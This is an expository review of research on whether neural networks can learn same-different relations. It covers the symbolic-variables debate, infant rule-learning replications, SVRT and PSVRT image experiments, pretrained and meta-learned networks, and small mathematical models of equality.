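# Relational reasoning in neural networks: the same-different problem, built-in relational structure and the role of language

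## Relational judgements and why neural networks were expected to fail at them

Relational reasoning is the ability to judge how things relate to one another, rather than what each thing is. The simplest case is judging whether two things are the same. A child shown two identical squiggles will call them the same, even if nobody has drawn that squiggle before. Image-recognition networks had trouble with this. Quanta Magazine's 2021 article *Same or Different?* describes networks that sorted such pairs almost perfectly when the outlines were one pixel thick, but often did barely better than chance after the experimenters thickened the outlines to two pixels.

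Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about such failures since the 1980s. Much of the disagreement is over whether a network can learn to apply a relation to new things through ordinary training, or needs something like algebraic variables built in.

A feature, such as being red, round or three-sided, belongs to one object. A relation holds between objects, and it can stay fixed while every feature changes. Two blue triangles are the same as each other and so are two red circles, yet the two pairs have no colour or shape in common. Ricci, Cadène and Serre (2020), in *Same-different conceptualization*, point out that this makes judging sameness different from recognising objects, the task that has shaped most image networks. To recognise a dog, a network has to link a collection of features to a label and ignore differences of position, lighting and pose. To judge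 sameness, it has to ignore which features the objects have, yet keep enough detail about each object to notice that two squiggles differ in a single bend. A network that recognises objects well may therefore still judge sameness poorly.

### The tasks

In the same-different task, the subject decides whether two items are the same, whatever the items are. The answer depends on which properties the experimenter counts. In the squiggle pictures, shape, size and orientation all had to match, so a squiggle and its mirror image counted as "different".

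Relational match-to-sample is more demanding because the subject has to compare one relation with another. The subject sees a sample pair, such as two apples, and chooses between two other pairs, such as two shoes or a cup and a key. The shoes are correct because they are the same as each other, as the apples are. With letters, XX goes with YY and not with AB. The items in the correct pair don't look like those in the sample, so the subject can't match them by appearance.

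An identity rule is a pattern defined only by which positions hold the same item. The syllables "ga ti ga" and "li na li" both follow the rule ABA, while "ga ti ti" follows ABB. Someone who has learned ABA can tell that "wo fe wo" fits it, even if they have never heard "wo" or "fe" before.

### The networks and how to test them

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that scales the signal it carries, and training changes these weights. The usual training method, back-propagation, compares the network's output with the correct answer and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

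The multilayer perceptron is the simplest design. It has a layer of input units, one or more hidden layers and an output layer, and every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image, so a filter for vertical edges can detect them anywhere. Its later layers combine edges into larger shapes and discard much of the information about exact position. A transformer divides its input into parts, such as words or image patches, and its attention layers compare every part with every other part. The result of each comparison determines how much information passes from one part to another.

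All of these designs work on numbers, so each item needs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. One scheme gives every word its own slot, with a 1 in that slot and 0 everywhere else. Another spreads each word over many slots, using values that are either arbitrary or learned during pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before training on the task of interest. Much of the dispute depends on which scheme is used.

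A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others before it has seen the data. Marcus (1998) gives an example in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*. A learner sees that 2 goes to 2, 4 to 4, 6 to 6 and 8 to 8. Most people would then say that 7 goes to 7. But the rule "copy even numbers, and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the four examples just as well, and it gives 6. Since the data fit both rules, the learner's inductive bias has to determine which one it uses.

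The choice of test therefore matters. An in-distribution test uses new items that look like the training items, such as new squiggles drawn by the same program. An out-of-distribution test uses items that look visibly different, such as filled shapes or photographs. Many shortcuts are enough to pass the in-distribution test. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) warn that if training and test items overlap at all, a network can memorise parts of the training set and learn a local approximation of sameness that happens to work on the test. They therefore let no item appear in both sets.

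Even wholly new test items may resemble the training items, though. A shortcut that depends on thin black outlines will still work on new shapes drawn the same way, but it should fail on photographs, where a general rule would still work. Passing an out-of-distribution test is therefore better evidence of an abstract rule than passing a test on new items of the same kind. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network might have the rule but represent the unfamiliar items too poorly to apply it.

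### The argument from variables

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind could not be a neural network, at least at the level at which psychology describes it. On the rival account, which they call Classical, thinking works on symbols that have parts, and its rules depend on how those parts fit together. For example, the rule that lets us infer "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" applies to every sentence of the form "S1 and S2".

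A network of the kind they had in mind might have one unit for "A and B" and another for "A". Training could strengthen the connection between them, and activating the first unit would then activate the second. But the strength of the connection reflects only how often the two units were active together. The unit for "A and B" does not contain the unit for "A" as a part, and the connection does not help the network get from "C and D" to "C".

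They held that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone able to think one thought can also think others with related content. Marcus gives the example of a listener who first hears the name Dweezil as the subject of a sentence and can immediately use it as the object of another. We would expect this if thoughts are built from reusable parts, whereas a network of learned associations could have one of these abilities without the other.

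Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a symbol system. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that follows: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to symbols. A perfect score on a same-different task would therefore not be enough to refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network might have achieved it by implementing a symbol system.

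Their argument is about thought in general. The psychologist Gary Marcus turned it into a claim that anyone can check on a small network. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the book *The Algebraic Mind*, starts from four training examples in which the output copies the input:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

The people Marcus asked answered 1111 for the test item 1111. A multilayer perceptron trained only on inputs that end in 0 generally output 1110.

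The cause lies in the way back-propagation changes a weight. For the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, the change is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_j\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\delta_j$ is the share of the error assigned to the receiving unit, and $\eta$ is a small constant. In every training example the last input digit is 0. Its activity is therefore 0, the product is 0, and the connections leading out of it never change. The last output digit, meanwhile, has 0 as its target every time. The error at the other three outputs plays no direct part in adjusting the weights that feed the fourth, so the network's success at copying three digits does not teach it to copy the last one. Marcus calls this training independence.

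Earlier experience with the last digit did not help either. Marcus trained a second network to invert all sixteen four-digit inputs, swapping 1s and 0s, and to copy only those that ended in 0. By then the last input unit had been active many times, but the network still could not copy 1111. In another simulation, a network was trained to predict the next word in "a rose is a rose" and in sentences of the same form about lilies and tulips. Given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket", even after training on other sentences that contained the word.

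A system with variables doesn't have this difficulty. It stores the rule f(*x*) = *x*, so it can substitute 1111 for *x* and get the answer even if it has never encountered 1111 before. A rule for "same" would work similarly. The system would assign one item to *x* and the other to *y*, then check whether they match.

Marcus's claim is about what networks with many units per variable can learn by back-propagation, and he does not deny that networks can represent rules. For example, if a single input unit carries a whole number as its level of activity, one connection with a weight of 1 will copy any number. That network could never learn a telephone directory, where the outputs follow no rule. Marcus also does not call the output 1110 a mistake, because the last digit was 0 in every example and the network, whose inductive bias differs from ours, extended that regularity.

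The claim also depends on the embedding. Marcus counts an input as outside the "training space" if it contains a feature value that never occurred in training, and the way the designer codes the items determines what counts as a feature value. Geiger and colleagues accept his result for networks in which each input number stands for one property or one item, and add a mathematical argument for it. They deny that it holds for networks in general, and report simulations in which networks with random or pretrained embeddings learned sameness and applied it to entirely new items.

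Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, extend the older concern to modern networks. Suppose a network has units for red, green, apple and pear, and all four are active. The scene could be a red apple with a green pear or a green apple with a red pear, and the same units would be active in both cases. To compare two objects, a network must keep their features separate. Greff and colleagues argue that ordinary networks do this badly because training fixes the routes along which information travels, and a new scene may need different ones.

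### The infant experiment

Marcus's argument depends on people extending rules to anything they meet. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that infants do so at seven months. Each infant listened to about two minutes of synthesised speech. Half heard sixteen ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga", three times each, and half heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". Twelve test trials followed, which used only new syllables, in sentences such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe". A light flashed beside the loudspeaker while the sentence repeated, and an observer timed how long the infant looked towards the light. Infants who had learned the pattern were expected to look longer when the new sentences broke it.

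Fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer at sentences that broke the pattern, averaging 9.0 seconds against 6.3 seconds for sentences that kept to it. The test syllables had never occurred in the training speech, so the infants could not have told the sentences apart by knowing which syllables tend to follow which. A second experiment removed an overlap in consonant sounds between the old and new syllables, and again fifteen of sixteen infants looked longer at the broken pattern. The third experiment compared AAB with ABB, because infants in the earlier experiments might have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not. All sixteen infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

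The finding became standard evidence for the view that infants learn algebraic rules, but later research gives reason to doubt it. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the original recordings and procedure, testing 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. On average, the infants looked for 6.60 seconds when sentences broke the pattern and 6.52 seconds when they followed it. The researchers also describe a 2019 meta-analysis of more than 60 studies, which found an overall effect but also signs that failed attempts had gone unpublished.

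The largest attempt so far had a similar result. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and found no evidence of rule learning. A Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was no effect. Neither age nor growing up with several languages made a difference. *Brief Report*, a follow-up with 86 of those infants, who were tested twice, six months apart, also found no evidence of rule learning.

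These results remove the best-known support for the idea that infants can learn identity rules by seven months, from only two minutes of speech. That matters for the choice of remedy, because the later the ability appears, the more time experience has had to produce it. The results do not show that infants cannot learn such rules. Looking time is an indirect measure, and Geambașu and colleagues suggest that two minutes of listening may not have been enough for Dutch infants because the syllables were synthesised for English and may have been too unfamiliar. The results also do not affect the argument about back-propagation, since it rests on an equation, and adults do answer 1111.

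### Three proposed remedies

One proposal is to change the architecture. If ordinary networks lack variables, or a way to represent two objects separately, designers can build in a component that compares them. Some researchers attach a neural network to a conventional symbolic program. Greff and colleagues prefer to give the network itself inductive biases from which symbol-like processing can emerge. Both approaches imply that a network with the right structure should learn sameness from few examples and extend it to items of a different kind, and that an ordinary network should keep failing out-of-distribution tests however much data it gets.

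A second proposal is to keep the architecture and change the training. On this view, early networks failed because their embeddings were poor and their training examples too narrow. Geiger and colleagues draw a parallel with pigeons, crows and baboons, which can learn to apply "same" and "different" to new items, but only imperfectly and after hundreds or even tens of thousands of trials. The animals do better when the training items are more varied. If networks are similar, the same design should pass or fail depending on its pretraining and the variety of its training examples, and its scores should improve gradually. A single ordinary network that passed a strict out-of-distribution test would be enough to show that a special component for comparison is unnecessary.

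The third proposal attributes relational reasoning to language, or to culture more broadly. Words such as "same" and "different" apply to shoes, squiggles and syllables alike, and hearing them may draw a learner's attention to the relation. If so, animals without language should fail at relational match-to-sample even if they manage simpler same-different tasks, and adding words to a network's training should help more than adding pictures. The ape evidence only partly fits this proposal. Geiger and colleagues note that the great apes that had succeeded at matching one "same" pair to another had either extensive experience with language or specialised training, and the success of the apes with specialised training fits the training account just as well.

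## Standard image networks trained on same-different tasks

To test directly whether standard image networks can judge sameness, researchers train them on thousands or millions of pictures labelled "same" or "different", then show them pictures they have not seen. The first large experiments seemed to show a basic flaw in convolutional networks. Later experiments used bigger networks, pretraining or a different training method and got much better scores, still without any special component for comparing objects. Researchers have since disagreed about how to interpret those scores.

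### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

Many of these experiments draw on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011 to compare people with machines. In each of its 23 problems, a rule divides black-on-white pictures of simple closed curves into two classes, and the learner has to work out the rule from examples. In problem 1, the class depends on whether the two shapes in a picture are identical. In problem 9, it depends on whether the largest of three shapes in a row is between the other two.

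Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained convolutional networks on all 23 problems. Earlier studies had found that such networks failed many of the problems, but each study had tried only a few designs, so a poor choice of design might have explained the failures. Kim and colleagues therefore built nine networks, combining two, four or six convolutional layers with three sizes of filter in the first layer. For each problem, they generated two million pictures, trained the networks on half, tested them on the other half, and reported the best network's score.

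The networks did uniformly worse on problems whose rule involved words such as "same" or "identical" than on problems about position, such as whether one shape touches another. They learned many of the spatial problems well, and the best and worst designs differed by less than 10% in accuracy on spatial problems. Deeper networks did significantly better than shallow ones on same-different problems, but even the best network stayed close to chance on some of them.

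Problem 20 was the hardest for the networks. It requires deciding whether one shape is the mirror image of the other, reflected across a line midway between them. Fleuret and colleagues' human participants learned this rule from about six examples on average. After a million examples, the best network's accuracy was still not significantly above chance.

The figures of six and a million do not measure quite the same thing. People usually take the test one picture at a time, sorting each into a class and learning from their errors, a procedure that *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) adapted for GPT-4. They also come to it with years of visual experience, including plenty of mirrors and matching objects, whereas the networks started from random weights.

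SVRT problems are also hard to compare with one another because their images differ. Some problems need two shapes and others three, and some need a large shape with a small one inside it. A same-different problem could be hard because of its pictures rather than its rule.

### The same pictures under two rules

Kim and colleagues designed a second test, the parametric SVRT (PSVRT), in which each item is a small square of randomly chosen light and dark pixels on a blank background. Every picture has two labels, one for a spatial rule (whether the items lie side by side or one above the other) and one for a same-different rule (whether at least two items are identical). Because both rules apply to the same pictures, any difference in difficulty has to come from the rule.

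The researchers could also change how much the pictures differed from one another. They varied the width of the items between 3 and 7 pixels, the number of items between 2 and 6, and the image size, meaning the area in which items could appear, between 30 and 180 pixels a side. The input to the network was always 180 pixels wide, with blank space around the smaller images.

They first found a network with four convolutional layers that easily learned both rules when two 4-pixel items appeared in a 60-pixel image. They then trained it from scratch ten times at each setting, using 20 million images each time. The program generated new images throughout training, so the network could not raise its score by memorizing them. They reasoned that a network able to learn the rule itself should learn it about as easily when the items have more room to move around.

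With the spatial rule, every run at every setting began learning immediately and soon approached 100% accuracy. With the same-different rule, accuracy either stayed at chance for a while, then jumped abruptly and leveled off, or stayed at chance throughout training. When images were larger than 60 pixels, more than half of the ten runs never rose above chance. In the runs that did learn, accuracy averaged over all of training fell from about 95% to 80% as image size increased. Adding items also lowered accuracy, but making them bigger had no visible effect.

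Larger networks did not remove the difficulty. Kim and colleagues tried a wider network and one with twice as many convolutional layers. Both reached higher accuracy in the runs where they learned the task, but more of their runs failed altogether.

The ten runs at each setting differed only in their random starting weights and the random pictures they received. So where some runs succeeded and others did not, the network could represent a solution, but the unsuccessful runs had failed to find it. Marcus described a different kind of failure, in which back-propagation never changes the weights that would have to change.

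### Subtraction templates

Kim and colleagues suggest that image size matters so much and item size so little because the networks learn what they call subtraction templates.

A convolutional network has no step in which it picks out one item and holds it up against another. It has only its filters. At each place in the picture, a filter multiplies the pixels it covers by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose that one region of a filter has positive weights, and a second region some distance away has the same weights with minus signs. When one item falls in each region, the filter's output is

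$$r = \sum_u w_u A_u - \sum_u w_u B_u = \sum_u w_u\,(A_u - B_u)$$

where $A_u$ and $B_u$ are the values of the pixels at position $u$ in the two items, and $w_u$ is the weight for that position. If the items are identical, every difference is 0 and so is the output. If they differ, the output will usually not be 0. Later layers then only have to check how far the output is from 0.

In a small example, each item has four pixels, each either 1 or −1, and the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The item 1, −1, 1, 1 has a weighted sum of 1 − 2 + 3 + 4 = 6. If the other item is identical, the result is 6 − 6 = 0. If the other item is 1, 1, 1, 1, its weighted sum is 10, and the result is 6 − 10 = −4.

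The same template works for any pair of patterns, including patterns that never occurred in training, so item size should not matter. The networks did as well on 7-pixel-wide items as on 3-pixel-wide ones. A network that memorised individual items would have done much worse on the larger size, because there are more than 500 trillion possible 7-pixel-wide items and only 512 possible 3-pixel-wide ones.

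But a template works for only one arrangement. If its two regions are twelve pixels apart and the items are twenty pixels apart, the filter compares an item with a piece of background. The network therefore needs a separate template for each direction and distance between the items. In a 30-pixel image, a 4-pixel item can be up to 26 pixels to the left or right of the other, and up to 26 pixels above or below it, which makes 53 × 53 = 2,809 offsets. In a 180-pixel image, there are 353 × 353 = 124,609. These counts include overlapping positions and count each pair in both orders, but the number of templates would still grow quickly with image size. The spatial rule doesn't need a template for each offset, because a coarse filter for "two things side by side" works at many distances.

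The account explains the effect of the number of items less well. Accuracy fell somewhat as items were added, but under the account the number should hardly matter, because one matching pair is enough to make a picture "same" and a network with the templates for two items could use them for six. Kim and colleagues call the account a working hypothesis. They inferred it from the settings that made learning harder and did not look for the templates inside the networks. Success on PSVRT also depends on how much training changes a network's internal features, which the mathematical results address.

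Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) put the result more bluntly in a shorter report of the same work, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, saying that the networks solve such tasks by rote memorisation. If the template account is right, the networks memorise arrangements rather than individual items, and would have no trouble with an unfamiliar item as long as it was in a familiar position relative to the other one.

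Kim and colleagues then separated the items themselves, splitting each picture into two with one item in each. They fed the two pictures through identical convolutional networks and joined the outputs before the final decision, a design called a Siamese network. The items kept their original positions, so their locations varied as much as before, but the network no longer had to find and separate them. It learned the same-different rule within five million pictures at every image size, with almost no sign of strain. But a relation network, which compares every pair of image regions without first separating the objects, strained much as the ordinary networks had.

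The researchers took this as evidence that the networks needed a way to separate objects. They argued that brains do this through attention, working memory and perceptual grouping, which rely on feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones. The networks they tested pass information only from earlier stages to later ones.

Separation makes the task easy when "same" means identical pixel for pixel, but it may not be enough otherwise. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes Siamese networks that had to decide whether two block figures were the same object seen from different angles. None learned to do this when the figures were rotated in depth, even when training introduced the angles one range at a time. However, they had only 2,048 training pairs, so more data might have helped.

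### Larger networks with pretraining

Six convolutional layers is few for an object-recognition network. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the SVRT experiment with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They started from a version pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, and trained it further on each problem. It scored above 90% on all 23 problems, including the same-different ones. It needed 28,000 training pictures per problem, whereas the smaller networks had failed with a million.

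Same-different problems were still harder to learn. When Funke and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 pictures, accuracy fell faster on same-different problems than on spatial ones. Starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones reduced accuracy only slightly on all but one of the spatial problems, but considerably more on the same-different problems. The difference Kim and colleagues had found between the two kinds of problem was therefore real, but it was in how much training data and pretraining the network needed.

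Funke and colleagues also object to the conclusion about feedback. Nobody knows how many examples a human visual system would need to learn both types of problem from scratch, so the networks' slow learning does not show that they work differently from people. The success of a network with separated objects shows that separation is one way to succeed, but not that it is necessary. ResNet-50 had succeeded without hand-separated objects or feedback.

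An experiment in the same paper gives a reason for caution about what ResNet-50 had learned. Funke and colleagues trained the network to tell closed outlines from outlines with a gap, which seems to require following a line all the way round. It scored 99.95% on new pictures of the same kind. When they changed the width or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance, even though they had reset its decision threshold for each new set of pictures. A second network, which could use only patches 33 pixels wide, scored close to 90% on the original task. It appears to have relied on the loose end of a short line, which in those pictures occurred only when the outline was open. ResNet-50 did not seem to depend on this clue, since it still did well when the clue was obscured. But the researchers had not expected small patches to be enough to solve the task, and same-different pictures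 may contain similar clues.

### Pictures of a different kind

Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers tested this for sameness in 2022 by training networks on the squiggles of SVRT problem 1, then showing them pictures that followed the same rule but looked different. Summarising their results in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) report that the networks tended to be right about pictures that resembled the squiggles, such as outlines of irregular polygons, and wrong about those that did not, such as arrows.

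In a later experiment, Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on 28,000 squiggle pictures and tested it on thirteen other sets. These included filled shapes, coloured outlines, arrows, rectangles and outlines two pixels thick instead of one, the change that had made the networks in the Quanta Magazine article fail. The network scored 99.0% on new squiggles and averaged 68.9% across the thirteen sets. A general rule should have worked on all thirteen, but the network scored above 90% on only two, irregular polygons and polygons with a gap, which both look much like squiggles.

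To test whether more varied training would help, Puebla and Bowers in 2022 trained networks on squiggles and most of the other kinds of picture, keeping back four kinds for testing. The networks did not learn a rule that carried over to the new kinds. When the two researchers repeated the experiment in 2024, the networks did well on nearly all the kinds they had trained on and clearly worse on the four they had not. Separating the objects by hand, as Kim and colleagues had done, also only partly improved performance on unfamiliar pictures.

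This is evidence against the simplest version of the training proposal, that a broader set of examples would be enough. But the four kinds of picture held out for testing show rectangles that differ only in height or width, straight lines that differ only in length, and joined pairs of squares or circles that differ in how the two parts fit together, whereas two random squiggles differ almost everywhere. A network could have learned to compare objects in general but with too loose a standard for calling them the same.

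### A transformer pretrained with captions

A transformer was the first network to clearly succeed on pictures of a different kind from those it was trained on. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which works on image patches. The networks had either no pretraining, ImageNet pretraining, or CLIP pretraining, which teaches a network to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

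The researchers used squiggles, handwritten characters, shapes with colours and textures, and photographs of objects. For each kind they made 6,400 training pictures from 1,200 objects, and kept other objects for testing. They trained each network on one kind of picture and tested it on all four. The table gives the median percentage accuracy over five runs for networks trained on squiggles.

| Network | Pretraining | New squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
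|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.8 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| Vision transformer | None | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 95.4 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| Vision transformer | CLIP | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |

The CLIP-pretrained transformer averaged 97.8% on the three kinds of picture it had not trained on, although one of its five runs did much worse than the rest. CLIP-pretrained transformers also scored between 80% and 90% on realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table, without training on such images. The objects were rotated at random, so even two that counted as the same did not match pixel for pixel.

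Without pretraining, the same transformer was close to chance even on new squiggles, so attention was not enough by itself. Attention may well help, though, and someone who believes in built-in structure could argue that a transformer is not an ordinary network in the relevant sense, because attention is a way of comparing things.

The training pictures mattered as much as the network. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained the CLIP-pretrained transformer on photographs, it scored 100% on new photographs, 99.8% on coloured shapes, 68.0% on characters and 50.0% on squiggles. Two different photographed objects nearly always differ in colour and texture, so a network can tell them apart without comparing their shapes, but squiggles differ only in shape.

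Tests on pictures in which these cues conflict support that explanation. When two objects matched in colour and texture but not in shape, the transformer called them "same" 89% of the time after training on coloured shapes and 2% of the time after training on the same shapes in plain grey.

Some of the failure on other kinds of picture comes from a badly placed threshold between "same" and "different". Tartaglini and colleagues also calculated how often a network gives a "same" picture a higher score than a "different" one, which does not depend on the threshold. For the transformer trained on coloured shapes, this figure was 91% on characters, although its accuracy was only 55.4%. It had mostly ranked the pictures correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. On squiggles the figure was 62%, so the network had trouble telling the two classes apart regardless of the threshold.

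Tartaglini and colleagues tested the transformer trained on squiggles on the picture sets from the 2022 study. On seven of the nine main sets it was perfect or nearly so. It had trouble with arrows, and it classified every picture in the "lines" set as "same". In that set, the objects labelled "different" are mirror images of each other. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers made new test pictures in which every "different" pair was an object and its reflection. Accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 97.7% to 51.6%, and on photographs from 96.7% to 51.8%. Pretraining often includes flipped copies of pictures, which may teach a network to treat an object and its reflection as the same.

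It also did badly on three of the four remaining sets. It called almost every picture of rectangles, straight lines, joined squares or joined circles "same", though for all but the squares it gave identical pairs a higher score on average. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the network measures how similar two objects are and answers "same" above a certain level. It would set that level while training on squiggles, which are easy to tell apart, so the level would be too low for two rectangles of slightly different height.

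Puebla and Bowers were not persuaded by the claim of general success. They trained a CLIP-pretrained transformer on their own squiggles, and it averaged 72.7% across all thirteen test sets, only slightly better than ResNet-50. They also pointed out that the claim was first based on tests that left out four of the thirteen sets, which had been among the hardest in the 2022 study. Tartaglini and colleagues used fewer training pictures and drew thicker lines, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups' results.

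The two sets of results conflict less than the dispute suggests. The transformer's judgement generalised to new colours, textures and kinds of object, which is hard to explain by a shortcut tied to thin black outlines. It did not generalise to cases where a small difference matters, or where the experimenters count a reflection as different. This is a shortcoming, since a person would see at once that two lines differ in length. But it seems more likely that the transformer uses the wrong standard of similarity than that it cannot compare objects.

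The gap between CLIP and ImageNet networks cannot show whether relational reasoning comes from language, because their training data differed in captions, quantity and variety. Tartaglini and colleagues mention captions, which can contain phrases such as "two of" or "the same", as a possible reason for the transformer's success. But CLIP networks also learn from 400 million images, while the ImageNet sets had 1.2 million for ResNet-50 and 14 million for the transformer, and the CLIP images are more varied. Vision transformers pretrained without captions provide a better test and are discussed with the studies of how trained networks compute relations.

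Some evidence suggests that CLIP pretraining does not supply the general same-different relation by itself. Tartaglini and colleagues froze the pretrained transformer and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings. When trained on squiggles, the classifier reached 81.9% accuracy on new squiggles but averaged only 53.2% on the other kinds of picture. The model could handle the other kinds when training on squiggles was allowed to change the whole network.

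### Convolutional networks trained by meta-learning

Like pretraining on millions of images, changing the training method can improve the result. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) tried this with the small convolutional networks of 2018, which had two, four or six layers and no pretraining.

They used ten kinds of picture, the SVRT squiggles and nine of the sets from the 2022 study. Call the error on kind $t$ with weights $\phi$ the loss $L_t(\phi)$. Conventional training looks for one set of weights that makes the total loss small:

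$$\sum_t L_t(\phi)$$

Meta-learning looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a little further training gives good results on each kind:

$$\sum_t L_t(\phi_t), \qquad \phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L_t(\theta)$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it is one ordinary training step.

The training consists of short episodes, each with one kind of picture. In each episode, a copy of the network trains on four to ten labelled pictures (the "support set") and is then tested on three others (the "query set"). The method then adjusts the original starting weights so that a copy trained on the same support set would do better on the query set. Conventional training reduces a network's error on the pictures it has just seen, whereas here what the network learns from some pictures has to help with others. Gupta and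 colleagues suggest that this favours the relation over details such as the angles of a particular shape, because those details are seldom useful for the next picture.

For comparison, they pooled all the pictures from the episodes and trained identical networks on them conventionally. Those networks scored at chance on new pictures of nearly every kind, whatever their depth, though the two-layer network reached 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines. With meta-learning, the two-layer network was still at chance on most kinds, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten kinds.

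The same design, given the same pictures, thus failed or succeeded depending on how the researchers trained it. Each failure in these experiments shows only what a network learned from particular pictures and starting weights under a particular training method. Proving that a design can never learn sameness takes a mathematical argument, not more failed runs. A success is more informative about ability because it shows that the design can represent the judgement and learn it under at least one kind of training.

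The conventional and meta-learning runs differed in learning rate as well as training method. The conventional networks used a rate of 0.001, while the meta-learning runs adjusted the starting weights at a rate of 0.0001. A different rate might have helped the conventional networks somewhat.

To see how the six-layer network handled unfamiliar kinds of picture, Gupta and colleagues trained it on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each kind in turn. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten. It was lower for arrows, scrambled shapes and lines, and lowest for lines, though still above chance. The ResNets in the 2022 study, which were much larger and pretrained on ImageNet, had performed at chance on lines.

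The comparison with those ResNets is not entirely fair, because the meta-trained network apparently received a few labelled examples of the new kind in each test episode's support set, and the ResNets received none. Some of the kinds also closely resemble each other. Regular polygons, for example, are not very new to a network trained on irregular ones, and the three kinds with lower scores are among those least like the rest. The ten kinds also did not include the rectangles, straight lines, joined squares and joined circles that the CLIP-pretrained transformer had almost always classified as "same".

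## Mathematical results on when a network can learn sameness

A network that judges pictures has to both find the objects and compare them. To study the comparison alone, several researchers have represented each item as a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a picture. This makes the task simple enough to prove results about every training run of a certain kind.

Two results on whether a multilayer perceptron can extend sameness to new items reach different conclusions, but both can be right because they assume different ways of turning items into numbers. One theorem implies that the network cannot do this, however long it trains. Another analysis predicts about 91% accuracy on new items after training on only three items.

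### Simulations with random vectors

Geiger and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 100 units. Its input was two vectors of ten random numbers each, joined end to end. The two vectors were identical in half of the training pairs and different in the rest. No pair appeared twice, and the test used only new vectors. The network's accuracy rose above chance almost immediately and became nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples.

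In some runs, the researchers first pretrained the vectors to encode up to ten arbitrary yes-or-no properties, comparable to being red or having four sides. The network learned sameness faster when the vectors encoded more properties, but it also learned sameness from random vectors without pretraining.

Geiger and colleagues next tried the identity rule ABA, using a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. They trained it on 380 sequences, all correct, made from 20 items. A standard language model picks its next word from a fixed list and learns never to pick words that don't occur in training, so they had the network output a vector instead and counted the nearest item as its answer. Given a new item, the network had to produce a different one and then the first one again. It learned to do this only after tens of thousands of examples,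 counting repeats, long after it had mastered the training sequences.

The hardest task was equality of equalities, the comparison that relational match-to-sample requires. The network received two pairs and had to answer "yes" if both were "same" pairs or both were "different" pairs. It needed nearly 100,000 examples with one hidden layer and more than 20,000 with two. The researchers also took a network that had already learned simple sameness and applied it to each pair, then a third time to its own two internal results. This network scored above chance with no training on the harder task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. However, the researchers had connected the three steps by hand, so the network did not have to discover that the task breaks down into three comparisons.

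These scores come from the best settings in a wide search, so they show what ordinary networks can learn rather than what they usually learn. The tests were also in-distribution, since the new vectors came from the same random source as the training vectors. The two items were supplied as separate vectors, so the network did not have to find them. Kim and colleagues had likewise found that sameness was easy to learn once they separated the items by hand.

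### A network of four units

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) show how a network that only multiplies, adds and sets negative numbers to zero can tell whether two vectors match. Their network has four hidden units, and they set its weights by hand.

Suppose each item consists of two numbers. Let $S$ be the sum of the first item's numbers and $S'$ the sum of the second's. Two of the hidden units respond to $S + S'$, one when it is positive and the other when it is negative, so together they give its size without the sign. The other two do the same for $S - S'$. The network's score is

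$$f = |S + S'| - \rho\,|S - S'|$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the negative output weights relative to the positive ones. A positive score means "same" and a negative score means "different".

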